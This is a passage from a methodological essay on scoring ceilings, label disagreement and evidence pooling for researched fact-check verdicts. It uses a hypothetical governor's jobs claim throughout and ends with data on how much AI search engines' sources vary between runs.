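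Evidence that labelers find in common can therefore put their agreement above a model's score. Evidence that only some of them find reduces their agreement more than it reduces a model's best possible score. On the governor's claim, replacing a shared evidence set with independent search lowers agreement by 21 points, from 78 to 57 percent, and the best possible score by 18 points, from 87 to 69 percent.

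A model can also beat human agreement without having expertise. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports models that outperformed people on cases with uncertain labels but were quite weak compared with people on cases with certain labels. On the governor's claim, a program that answers "true" to everything reaches the 69 percent ceiling without any knowledge of jobs. To tell a good model from a bad one, a project needs a mix of true and false claims on which labelers mostly agree.

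### Correcting scores for people who change their answers

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object instead that scoring models against majority votes makes them look too good. If six of ten people call a comment toxic, a model that labels it toxic gets full credit even though four of the ten disagree. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues compare the model with each person individually, after removing the estimated noise from that person's answers.

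Their target is the primary label, the one a person would give most often if asked many times with no memory of earlier answers. Suppose a person departs from her primary label with probability f each time. With two possible labels, her answers on two occasions differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f), so repeated labels reveal f:

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If a share p of the recorded labels are "toxic", the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is (p − f) / (1 − 2f), with any negative result set to zero. In one group of comments, people contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, which gives an f of about 0.18. If 60 percent of people called a comment in this group toxic, the estimated share who usually consider it toxic would be about 65 percent.

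Gordon and colleagues used this method to calculate ceilings for an "oracle", an imaginary model that always gives the majority's answer:

| Task | Score | Oracle against recorded labels | Oracle against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
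| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the toxic comments, a real model had a nearly perfect score of 0.973 against majority votes. After the correction it scored 0.726, close to the oracle's 0.734, which is the limit for this task because people disagree.

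The credibility task is the most similar to the governor's claim. Twenty-six freelance workers rated 50 articles, which the team sorted into "credible", "not credible" and "not sure". This dataset had no repeated labels, so the team estimated f from how well an algorithm could reproduce each person's ratings. On toxic comments, where both methods were possible, this substitute gave a ceiling of 0.806, compared with 0.734 from repeated labels, so the 62.6 percent is probably too high as well.

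The team tested the method on 2,662 cases in which one person had labeled the same comment at least three times, and treated that person's most common answer as the primary label. The correction moved the oracle's accuracy 27 percent closer to its accuracy against these primary labels, and its ROC AUC 36 percent closer.

A project that collects researched verdicts has to decide what counts as a repeated judgment before it uses the correction. Suppose all labelers are alike and each could research the governor's claim again from scratch, with no memory of the first attempt. If a labeler has a 69 percent chance of saying "true" on each attempt, her two verdicts will differ 43 percent of the time. The formula then gives an f of 0.31, and the share of labelers whose primary label is "true" becomes (0.69 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.62) = 100 percent.

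The result is correct, because each of these labelers would say "true" more often than "false". The ceiling against primary labels is therefore 100 percent, though the ceiling against recorded verdicts is still 69 percent. The correction treats an unlucky search as a careless error, so it removes all the noise from differences in the evidence labelers found. If labelers judged their own saved pages again, their inconsistency would come only from their reasoning, and the correction would leave the differences in evidence in the data.

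Gordon and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. A fact-checker who judges the same article differently at different times may have focused on different parts of it each time, and might accept either answer. The correction gives a model no credit for predicting the answer she chooses less often.

The uncorrected column is the right one for predicting the next recorded verdict. *Choosing between one verdict, the spread of verdicts and the verdict on pooled evidence* discusses when another target would be better.

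### Ceilings from too few verdicts

With only one verdict per claim, the most common verdict always matches all the data, so the ceiling appears to be 100 percent. With a few verdicts, the ceiling is still too high, because a small group can by chance agree more than the population it comes from. The table shows the average ceiling a project would get for the governor's claim if it calculated directly from a small number of labelers.

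| Labelers | Apparent highest match rate | Apparent lowest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.143 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.171 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.193 |
| Unlimited | 69% | 0.214 |

Multiplying the apparent variance by m/(m − 1), where m is the number of labelers per claim, removes the bias in the squared error. Even two labelers are therefore enough if there are many claims.

The match rate has no such simple correction, but a project can put bounds on it. With four labelers, the most common verdict matches 74 percent of their verdicts on average, which is higher than the true rate of 69 percent. If three of them vote and the project checks the result against the fourth labeler's verdict, the match rate averages 60 percent, which is too low because three people often pick the less common verdict by chance.

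A small test set is a separate problem, because even a perfect predictor's score varies by chance. On 100 verdicts like those on the governor's claim, such a predictor could easily score anywhere from 60 to 78 percent, so a score above the ceiling may be luck.

Chance-corrected measures such as Krippendorff's alpha are even less stable when one verdict is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes four sets of texts in which fewer than 14 percent of labels were positive. Annotators agreed more than 85 percent of the time, but alpha was below 0.45, and with only 100 texts, changing a single label could change alpha dramatically. An alpha of 0.45 does not mean that accuracy has a ceiling of 45 percent. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends reporting confidence intervals with agreement figures, and ceilings should be reported with them for the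 same reason.

### Ceilings from the wrong task

Shared packets make it easy to collect several verdicts per claim, but they give the wrong ceiling for free search. Suppose a project gives packets to readers in the same 70 to 30 proportions that searchers would find and calculates a ceiling of 87 percent. It then gives a model only the question and compares its verdicts with those of people who searched for themselves. A perfect model would score 69 percent and appear to be 18 points short, and the project might work for months to close a gap that better reasoning could not close. With a single packet that contained only report A, the apparent shortfall would be 21 points.

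The opposite mistake makes an ordinary model look exceptionally good. If the project took its 69 percent ceiling from free search but tested a model on packets that the model had also read, a score of 80 percent would seem to exceed the ceiling, even though the relevant ceiling would be 87 percent.

A published agreement figure can also come from a different group of labelers than the one that labeled the data. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found that models could exceed the usual agreement between doctors on whether a recording of brain activity was normal. One team had labeled the recordings, and a model can learn to copy one team's judgment. On a second dataset with less uniform labels, the models came close to the top of the 82 to 88 percent range reported for human agreement. If one person made all the researched verdicts, they would not vary between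 people, but they would still depend on her luck in searching. Some evidence-path noise would therefore remain, even with no second labeler to reveal it.

A model and the people it is compared with also need to be scored against the same target. If the four journalists are interchangeable, a perfect predictor would have a correlation of 0.81 with one of them but 0.94 with the average of all four, because averaging reduces noise in the target. Resnick and colleagues found this mismatch in an earlier study of news articles, which scored lay panels against the average of three fact-checkers but a single fact-checker against only one other. The lay panels did better in that comparison, but the fact-checker did better when both were scored against a single fact-checker.

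### A high score is not a sign of truth

The predictor reaches 69 percent on the governor's claim by answering "true", which the correction contradicts. A predictor that answered "false" would be right but would match only 31 percent of verdicts. The low score would accurately measure how well it predicts labelers, but a project that wanted a fact-checker would reject the better model if it relied on that score.

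The ceiling does not measure the quality of the verdicts. It rises to 90 percent if every labeler reads only report A and falls to 80 percent if every labeler also reads the correction. A project can also score the model against more thorough research on a sample of claims. If the model agrees more with the labelers while its score against the thorough research gets worse, it is learning to repeat errors caused by evidence the labelers missed.

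## Choosing between one verdict, the spread of verdicts and the verdict on pooled evidence

A project that collects several verdicts on a claim has to decide which result to treat as the answer, or as the target for a predictor. It can use a single verdict, usually the majority's. It can use the verdict distribution, which is the share of labelers who would reach each verdict if many researched the claim separately. Or it can use the pooled-evidence verdict, which labelers reach after each reads everything the group found.

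The three options give different results for the governor's claim about jobs. Most labelers find only report A, so the majority verdict is "true". The spread of verdicts is 69 percent "true" and 31 percent "false". But when all the labelers have read both report A and correction B, 80 percent say "false".

Recruiting more labelers who search alone only makes the majority for "true" more secure. The table shows how the same labelers would vote before and after sharing what they found, assuming they judge the shared documents as fresh readers would.

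| Labelers | Chance that most say "false" before sharing | Chance that someone finds correction B | Chance that most say "false" after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 30% | 31% |
| 3 | 23% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 18% | 83% | 79% |
| 15 | 6% | over 99% | 99% |
| 25 | 2% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 15 labelers, at least one almost certainly finds the correction, but the vote is still "true" 94 percent of the time. A vote among many people who each search alone would favor "false" only if more than 57 percent of them found the correction.

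### The case for a single verdict

Many decisions require one answer. A website either puts a warning on the governor's claim or doesn't. Even people who want to preserve disagreement accept this. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, give the example of a court, which has to issue one binding ruling. Judges who can't agree decide by majority vote and record the dissenting opinions. A fact-checking project could similarly publish one verdict along with the main reason some labelers rejected it.

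Single verdicts also take much less research time. A project needs about 82 labelers to estimate the share who say "true" about the governor to within 10 percentage points. At five hours each, that is 410 hours of research on one claim. In the same time, the project could get one verdict on each of 82 claims.

Some questions also have a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's outlook, such as whether the state lost jobs in two of those months. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which sets out a statistical framework for human labeling, starts with a model in which each item has one true label. It then gives each annotator a separate "true" label for tasks where people interpret the same material differently, such as judging whether a comment is toxic. The governor's claim seems to fit the first model.

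That is a good reason to look for the right answer, but a majority vote can't fix a mistake that most labelers make because they never saw the correction.

The framework's two sources of disagreement don't describe this case well either. They are differences in what annotators believe the correct label is and inconsistency in how they express those beliefs. A labeler who has read only report A believes that "true" is correct and would probably say so again if asked about the same report. Her disagreement with someone who found the correction would therefore look like a difference of interpretation, although the two might interpret every document identically.

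### The case for the whole distribution

Researchers who label text for language technology have debated for years whether to keep disagreement or remove it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the name "human label variation" to disagreement that arises because people see a question differently or because several answers are plausible. On the view that much of this disagreement is worth keeping, a project that reduces ten labels to the most common one discards part of the answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, describes how this view has spread from collecting labels to testing models. Shared competitions now compare a model's predicted distribution of labels with the observed one.

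Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) ran one of the main experiments behind this position in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They took 100 pairs of short sentences from each of five datasets and had 50 Mechanical Turk workers judge each pair. The workers used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After removing unreliable workers and unusable pairs, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgments each.

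They then tested whether the disagreements looked like random error around one true answer. For each pair of sentences, they held back ten judgments and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, which represents one answer plus noise. The second could combine several bell curves, which represent separate clusters of opinion. If the extra clusters were accidents of the sample, they should have made predictions of the held-back judgments worse, but they rarely did. Most pairs had a single consensus answer, but for about 20 percent, a second cluster had more than a fifth of the weight. In one of these, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

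Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that models should predict the full distribution of human judgments, so that users can decide how to handle disagreement. Suppose a website considers leaving a false claim unmarked four times as bad as putting a warning on a true one. It should then add a warning whenever the chance that a claim is false exceeds 20 percent. A single verdict of "true" on the governor's claim would give its editors no reason to act, but learning that 31 percent of labelers said "false" might. That share is not the probability that the claim is false, but it is a useful sign that something in the evidence changed some people's minds.

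The distribution also shows whether a claim splits labelers 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, and it suits scoring methods that reward honest probabilities. *Training and testing a predictor of the spread of search outcomes* covers these methods.

But the experiment does not show that every stable disagreement should be kept. All the workers saw the same two sentences and did no research, so their disagreement was reasoning noise. Evidence-path noise would pass the same test. If labelers gave probabilities for the governor's claim, those who had read only report A would probably cluster near one value and those who had read both documents near another. A new sample of labelers would produce the same two clusters. The test can distinguish stable disagreement from random error, but it can't show whether one more document would end the disagreement.

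### Whether a missed document counts as a point of view

Sixty-nine percent of labelers call the governor's claim true. This includes 63 percent who never saw the correction and only 6 percent who read it and still called the claim true. Because 91 percent of the "true" verdicts come from labelers who lacked the most important document, it would be a mistake to read the distribution as a range of legitimate opinion.

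Xu and colleagues distinguish human label variation from annotation error, but a label that differs because someone missed a document doesn't fit either category. They define errors as labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as carelessness, a misunderstanding of the instructions or a software fault. A labeler who trusts an official jobs report without seeing correction B has a valid reason for her label, but she isn't expressing a value or an outlook. Xu and colleagues also argue that variation should be an end in itself (a *Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the plurality of human values. That is a strong argument for the kind of data they have in mind, such as judgments about which of two chatbot answers is kinder or more helpful. It gives no reason to preserve differences that arise because a search engine ranked correction B seventh.

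The evidence they cite comes from similar data. In two collections of preferences between chatbot answers, annotators disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. The annotators had the competing answers in front of them. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) also describes it as established that disagreement is signal, but it is referring to subjective tasks. Nobody has established this for factual claims that people research separately.

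Newer work tries to separate meaningful disagreement among annotators from noise. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for treating all variation in labels as meaningful. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while preserving systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data, the model recovered the right labels better than traditional methods of combining annotators' labels.

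A method of this kind could mistake evidence-path noise for a difference of perspective. In the earlier example of partisan searching, 83 percent of the governor's supporters and 55 percent of her opponents say "true". This gap comes entirely from what the two groups typed into the search box, and it would disappear if both groups read the same documents. But it is systematic and follows the labelers' backgrounds, just as a difference of perspective would.

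Defenders of the spread of verdicts can fairly reply that describing people's conclusions doesn't endorse them. A campaign that wants to know how many voters will believe the governor after looking into her claim needs the 69 percent figure, which includes everyone who misses the correction. Removing the effect of bad luck in searching would make the figure wrong for that purpose.

A second difficulty is that the distribution alone doesn't show whether labelers disagree because they found different evidence. Suppose every labeler reads the same two documents about another claim, and 69 percent say "true". The distribution is identical to the one for the governor's claim, but sharing evidence wouldn't change it because everyone already has the same documents. For the governor's claim, sharing evidence would lower the proportion saying "true" from 69 to 20 percent. A project can tell the two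 claims apart only by using source logs or by collecting a second distribution after labelers have shared their evidence.

### The case for pooling the evidence

People who ask whether the governor's claim is true usually want to know about the claim, not which page a labeler happened to open. The labelers would probably agree. If you showed correction B to those who said "true" after reading only report A, most would change their verdict and few would object to seeing it, because it helps them answer the question they were trying to answer.

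Pooling evidence also brings the verdict closer to the conclusion a person would reach after a long time, which is what Ought wanted to predict. This is because a group that shares its evidence is much more likely than one labeler to have found the correction.

In *Knowing Our Limits* (2019), Nathan Ballantyne argues that people should often be less confident when they know there is evidence they haven't seen. In one of his examples, a woman studied free will years ago and formed a view. She now stands in a library in front of dozens of books on the subject that she has never opened, some of which contain arguments against her view.

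Fantl (2020), in a review of the book, outlines the argument. Unread evidence on a controversial question often gives you a defeater, which is a reason to give up a belief or hold it less firmly. You could ignore the defeater if you had a reason to dismiss the unread evidence, such as knowing that tobacco companies had paid for a set of studies on nicotine. Often you have no such reason, so you should often be less confident in your controversial beliefs.

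Fantl doubts Ballantyne's premise that people have no reason to dismiss evidence they haven't read. He agrees that they can seldom point to a specific fault in it, but thinks everything else they know may justify staying confident. If someone shows you a clever proof that 2 equals 1, you can reasonably reject it before you find the mistake. Whether you can reasonably dismiss evidence against a controversial belief in the same way depends on how strongly the total evidence supports that belief, and Fantl says Ballantyne spends little time on that.

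Some philosophers make a related argument, using examples that Gilbert Harman published in 1973, that evidence a person lacks can make her belief unjustified. Goldberg objects in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that Harman drew a weaker conclusion. In Harman's view, the missing evidence can prevent a belief from counting as knowledge, but the belief remains justified.

Both replies help the labeler who read only report A. He had an official source and no sign of trouble, so his 92 percent confidence may have been reasonable, even if a little high. Ballantyne's argument would at most have given him reason to be less sure. It couldn't have shown him that the answer was "false", because he didn't know what the unread evidence contained.

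The people running the project are in a different position once another labeler has logged correction B, because they then have the correction and know what it says. Fantl's defense no longer helps them, since their total evidence now includes a document that contradicts the claim. If they publish "true" because most labelers said so, they are ignoring evidence in their own files. Goldberg's distinction also explains why a labeler can deserve no blame for a verdict that nobody should publish. Her belief may have been justified, but readers want an answer that takes the known evidence into account.

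### Where pooling can go wrong

The most obvious objection to pooling is that it takes more time, though this matters less when the research is slow. If five labelers each search for five hours and then spend an hour reading what the others found, pooling raises the total from 25 hours to 30. In ThinkAgain's eight-minute task, four minutes of extra reading would have increased the time by half.

Bad sources are a more serious problem. Suppose a partisan blog has published a fake correction that 5 percent of labelers would find. When people search alone, it can affect only those labelers' verdicts. In a pool of 20 labelers, there is a 64 percent chance that somebody finds it, and then everybody reads it. Pooling spreads rare misleading documents as efficiently as rare accurate ones, so it helps only if readers can usually tell them apart. This can't be assumed, because in experiments by Aslett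 and colleagues, people who searched for information about false stories became more likely to believe them.

Even a pool of accurate documents can be too big. Twenty labelers might submit report A, the governor's press release and dozens of articles that repeat them, with one link to the correction near the bottom. If only half the readers notice that link, 55 percent will say "true", and the majority verdict will be the same as it was without pooling. Removing copies and marking which facts each page contains, as a project would do with source logs, reduces this risk.

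Pooling also has no natural stopping point, because more labelers may find more evidence. Suppose that a later notice, which only 1 percent of labelers find, withdraws correction B. The chance that at least one labeler finds it is about 5 percent with five labelers and 63 percent with 100. The pooled verdict could therefore be "false" in a small project and "true" in a large one. A pooled verdict is incomplete without the date and the number of people who searched.

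A project's organizers can set a rule for when to stop adding labelers, but the rule works only for documents that are fairly easy to find. If 30 more labelers find nothing new, the organizers can be about 95 percent confident that they haven't missed any document that a tenth of labelers would find, but they will have learned almost nothing about a document that one in a hundred would find.

Pooling may not produce agreement either. After everyone has read both documents about the governor, a fifth still say "true". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether more context would help people agree, and found that they disagreed more. They took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced one word in each, and asked workers whether the new sentence followed from the original. Some workers saw only the two words, some the two sentences, and some the whole paragraph around the original sentence. The variance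 of their judgments rose from 0.34 with words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs.

The researchers call this result exploratory because long texts are tiring to read, which could raise the variance without any real difference of opinion. A measure of separate clusters of opinion, which tiredness should affect less, rose from words to sentences but hardly at all from sentences to paragraphs. Reading a paragraph of background is also different from reading a document that contradicts a claim. Still, we can't assume that giving people more to read will make them agree.

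Because disagreement remains, a project that pools evidence still has to decide whether to report one verdict or a distribution. It is really making two separate choices:

| | One verdict | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers use only their own searches | "True" | 69% "true", 31% "false" |
| Labelers read everything that all of them found | "False" | 20% "true", 80% "false" |

For the governor's claim, the choice of evidence matters more than the format, because either format misleads readers if the labelers never share the correction.

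### What voting leaves out

Voting combines people's answers, while pooling combines the evidence they read. The most relevant evidence on the difference comes from forecasting. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2023) examines why combining forecasts makes them more accurate. It applies a range of methods for combining forecasts to four years of data from the Good Judgment Project, and uses the BIN model to divide forecasting errors into bias, missing information and noise.

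Simple averaging improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. For forecasts that untrained individuals made 30 days before a question closed, the reduction in noise improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. But averaging also increased bias and lost some information, which together worsened the score by about 0.02, so the net improvement was about 0.05. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 helped only a little more, mostly by removing more noise.

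Averaging loses information because it treats every disagreement as noise. If one forecaster gives an unusual answer because she knows something the others don't, the average dilutes her answer along with the careless ones. The loss was most visible shortly before the outcome, when news was coming out and some forecasters had seen more of it than others. Likewise, labelers judging the governor's claim all have much the same evidence before the labor department publishes correction B, so a vote loses little. Afterward, the correction is the most important evidence available, and labelers who miss it can outvote those who find it.

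Two other methods also increased the information in the combined forecast. One was a statistical technique, the regularized Bayesian aggregator, which is designed to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from different information. The other was a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes and the price is the combined forecast. The market increased the information more than any other method that didn't need records of past performance.

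The statistical technique would probably fail on the governor's claim, because it uses only people's answers, which don't show that the minority has a better document. With a large crowd, it usually moves the average further from 50 percent, on the assumption that many people together have more information than any one of them. If the labelers' probabilities averaged 69 percent, it would tend to move the result closer to "true". A market might do better, since a labeler who had found the correction could bet heavily on "false", but somebody would still have to establish the right answer to pay the winners.

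Satopää and colleagues suggest a simpler solution for anyone who plans to average forecasts, which is to give the forecasters the same information first. They describe an electronics company where a dedicated team collected information from the different departments and then asked every department to base its forecast on that information. For researched judgments, this means pooling the evidence before taking a vote, so that mostly reasoning noise is left for the vote to remove.

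The study didn't test this advice directly, because it compared ways of combining forecasts that people had already made, and no group received a shared packet of documents. The best support for the advice is that the forecasts of people who worked in teams contained less noise to begin with. For superforecasters, who worked in teams, a plain average did about as well as more complicated methods, except shortly before the outcome. The tournament's questions were also about future events, where the decisive evidence may not exist yet. A single document is more likely to settle a claim about last year's jobs, so voting on such a claim may lose even more information.

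One advantage of voting over pooling is that it limits the damage from a misleading document that only a few labelers find, such as the fake correction on the partisan blog. Averaging may have helped forecasters similarly, since BIN noise includes the effect of misleading evidence and some of the noise that averaging removed may have come from bad sources that only a few of them had read. But voting also deprives a project of a rare document that is right, so it is safer when labelers are poor judges of sources, and pooling is better when they are good ones.

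### Which target suits which use

A project that keeps every labeler's verdict and source log can later switch between reporting one verdict, the spread of verdicts and a verdict on the pooled evidence. If it keeps only the majority verdict, it can't recover the spread or pool the evidence that labelers found. Xu and colleagues also ask for the release of individual labels, and mention a dataset of chatbot preferences that at first included only the average of five annotators' scores and later added the individual scores.

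| Use | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a warning on a claim | One verdict on pooled evidence, with the dissenters' main reason | Readers want to know whether the claim is true, and the correction bears on that |
| Predicting what people will conclude after their own research | Distribution from separate searches | Many of them will miss the correction too |
| Sorting thousands of claims on a small budget | One separate verdict per claim | Mistakes cost little if someone checks the important claims again |
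| Finding claims that need more research | Distributions before and after pooling | A large change means that the verdict depends on who found what |
| Training an assistant to follow people's considered judgments | Distribution on pooled evidence | People would want the assistant to know about the correction, and some would still disagree |
| Questions of taste or values | Distribution, separately for groups that differ | No document would settle the question |
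| Claims surrounded by unreliable sources | One verdict on pooled evidence that a skilled researcher has screened, or a vote among separate searchers if nobody can screen it | Unscreened pooling would show everyone the worst pages |

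## Training and testing a predictor of the spread of search outcomes

A model that predicts what people will conclude after their own research has to estimate the verdict distribution. For the governor's claim, that is 69 percent "true" and 31 percent "false". A project can train the model on one verdict per question if it has enough questions, but it needs several verdicts on at least some of them to test the model properly.

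### Learning from one verdict per question

Suppose the predictor gives "true" a probability of 50 percent for claims like the governor's. Training with logarithmic loss moves the predictor's log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), in proportion to y − q, where q is the predictor's probability of "true" and y is 1 if the labeler said "true" and 0 if she said "false". Each "true" verdict therefore pushes the log-odds up by 0.5, and each "false" verdict pushes them down by 0.5. Because 69 percent of the verdicts are "true", the average push is 0.69 × 0.5 − 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.19 upward. The average push is zero only when q reaches 0.69, which is also where the average squared error is lowest.

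The verdicts can all come from different claims, as long as the claims share something the predictor can detect, such as a politician quoting official job figures. But one verdict per claim can't show whether an average reflects disagreement about each claim or differences between claims. In one collection, 69 percent of labelers might call each claim true and the rest call it false. In another, labelers might all agree on every claim, with 69 percent of the claims judged true and the rest false. Collecting one verdict per claim would produce the same data in both cases. A predictor that couldn't tell the claims apart would give every claim a 69 percent chance of being judged true, which is perfect for the first collection but poor for the second.

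A project with several verdicts per question can train a predictor on the distribution of those verdicts, which is called soft-label training. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared this with training on the majority's answer, using three datasets of text and images. They measured the KL divergence from people's answers, which is the extra logarithmic loss from using the predicted distribution in place of the real one. Soft-label training reduced this divergence by 32 percent on average, and its accuracy was at least as good on every dataset.

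A predictor trained on majority votes would learn to answer 100 percent on the governor's claim. Training on soft labels avoids this mistake, and so does training on single verdicts drawn at random. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that training on labels drawn at random from people's answers has the same expected objective as soft-label training. The random draws make each training step noisier, especially where people disagree.

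That method draws a new label on each pass through the data, but a project with one verdict per claim has to reuse the same verdict. A large model trained on the same claim many times may memorize the verdict and answer close to 0 or 100 percent. The project should stop training when the score on claims outside the training set stops improving.

Another way to get more information from each person is to ask for a probability for every possible label, as *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) proposes. This helps less with researched judgments, because a labeler who has read only report A may give one label a probability of 92 percent without being able to know that 30 percent of labelers will find a correction she has never seen.

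### Dividing 1,000 verdicts between breadth and repeats

If a project can collect 1,000 researched verdicts and sets aside 700 for training and 300 for testing, it should usually collect one training verdict on each of 700 claims. Suppose 70 of the training verdicts concern one type of claim, and the share of labelers who call a claim of this type true averages 69 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between claims. Collecting one verdict on each of 70 claims gives an estimate of that average with a standard error of 5.5 points, compared with 7.3 points for five verdicts on each of 14 claims.

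Studies of other rating tasks also support rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each on half as many documents. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that, with a large budget, labeling more items can be better than labeling the same items repeatedly, but only under particular assumptions about comparing two options.

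Testing is different because it also has to estimate how much of the predictor's error could be removed. The next table gives standard errors for four ways to allocate the 300 test verdicts, assuming that half the claims are like the governor's, that labelers agree unanimously on the other half, and that the predictor is perfect.

| Test claims × verdicts per claim | Predictor's squared error | Lowest possible squared error | Gap between the two |
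|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 0.009 | can't be estimated | can't be estimated |
| 150 × 2 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 60 × 5 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| 30 × 10 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.004 |

Collecting one verdict per claim gives the most precise score but doesn't show whether the score is good. Sixty claims with five verdicts each is a reasonable compromise. Ten verdicts per claim would measure the gap more precisely in this example, but a real predictor does better on some claims than on others, and 30 claims may not include enough of the hard ones.

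Comparing two predictors can take many more verdicts per claim. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked for the best number of raters per item for reliable comparisons. When the analysis accounted for how each rater behaves across items, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Rating text takes far less time than research, so a project whose verdicts take five hours each may be able to detect only large differences between predictors.

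A project should choose at least its test claims at random, because the claims that divide people can be hard to identify in advance. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests using repeats efficiently by saving them for claims that will probably divide people. It found a moderate correlation between the disagreement its models predicted from the items alone and the disagreement among raters, but the models often underestimated disagreement on the items where people took opposing sides. A predictor would also have trouble with the governor's claim, because nothing in its wording indicates that a correction exists.

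### Predicting the search and the verdict separately

If the project has kept source logs, it can split the prediction into two steps:

p(verdict | question) = Σ p(evidence set | question) × p(verdict | evidence set, question)

The sum runs over all the evidence sets that labelers might end up with. The search step estimates how likely each set is, and the reading step estimates what labelers conclude from it. For the governor's claim, the probability of "true" is:

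0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

A predictor trained to predict the verdict directly from the question can also learn to output 0.69, but the two-step version is more useful when the evidence changes. If the search engine starts to rank correction B first and 80 percent of labelers now find it, only the search step changes, and the new prediction is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. The direct predictor would still output 0.69 until the project collected new verdicts and retrained it.

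This works only if the labelers who newly find the correction respond to it as the earlier finders did. In the earlier example, the 30 percent who found it were skeptics, and 20 percent of them still said "true", compared with 40 percent of other labelers shown the same documents. If 80 percent of labelers find the correction, the added 50 percent are non-skeptics, and the share saying "true" is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.44. Assuming that all finders respond like the skeptics would give 0.34.

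A project can avoid this error by estimating the reading step from randomly assigned packets. In that example, 84 percent of readers call the claim true after reading report A alone and 34 percent after reading both documents, so the predicted share is 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.34 = 0.44. This matches the actual share exactly because the correction lowers the share by 50 points among both skeptics and non-skeptics. If the correction affected the two groups differently, the prediction would be off, but by less than the original error.

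Real labelers could usually find more than two different evidence sets. Even if the sets are defined by their facts instead of their web addresses, ten facts allow 1,024 combinations. The practical solution is to draw evidence sets at random from the search step, predict the verdict for each and average the predictions. For a claim that nobody has researched yet, the project also needs a source for those evidence sets.

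### Running an AI search many times

An AI system that can search the web could supply them:

1. The project gives the system the claim in a fresh session and limits how long it can search.
2. It saves every page the system opened, repeats the process many times and marks which of the relevant facts each run found.
3. It uses the share of runs that found each combination of facts as the search step.
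4. It feeds each combination to a reading step trained on human verdicts and averages the results.

The prediction does not use the system's own verdicts, because they would replace people's reasoning with the machine's. If 30 percent of runs find correction B, an estimate of that share from 50 runs has a standard error of 6.5 points. Finding the correction changes the chance of a "true" judgment by 70 points, so the final prediction has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

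Training a predictor of the spread requires runs with different results, and runs do differ. The Deep Research reports that Pykälä and Kaski collected rarely cited the same web addresses. They agreed more on the organizations, products and other named things they mentioned, but the median overlap was still only 0.12. For most categories, new names were still appearing at a nearly constant rate in the tenth report. A project can plot how the number of distinct facts bearing on its claim grows with each run, and should add runs until new facts stop appearing.

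Simpler search products vary less. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT 80 questions 20 times each, using two of its fast "Instant" versions. More than 40 percent of the pages it retrieved for a question appeared in only one run, and fewer than 10 percent appeared in at least 14. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) repeated prompts on several AI search engines within a single day, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the websites that three engines cited. In the table, overlap is the number of items found in both runs divided by the number found in either.

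| Study | Items compared | Average or typical overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Pykälä and Kaski | Addresses cited by Google's Deep Research | 0.01 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Pages retrieved by ChatGPT | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Websites those pages came from | 0.40 to 0.41 |
| *Don't Measure Once* | Sources given by AI search engines | 0.32 to 0.43 |
| *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* | Websites cited by Gemini, SearchGPT and Perplexity | 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 |

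How much the sources vary depends on both the system and the question. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), one agent's reports shared 5 percent of their sources on average, while another agent drew 94 percent of its citations from the same nine documents, mostly company filings. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) ran the same queries through a research assistant twice. The share of references that reappeared ranged from 34.2 percent for one query to 95.5 percent for another.

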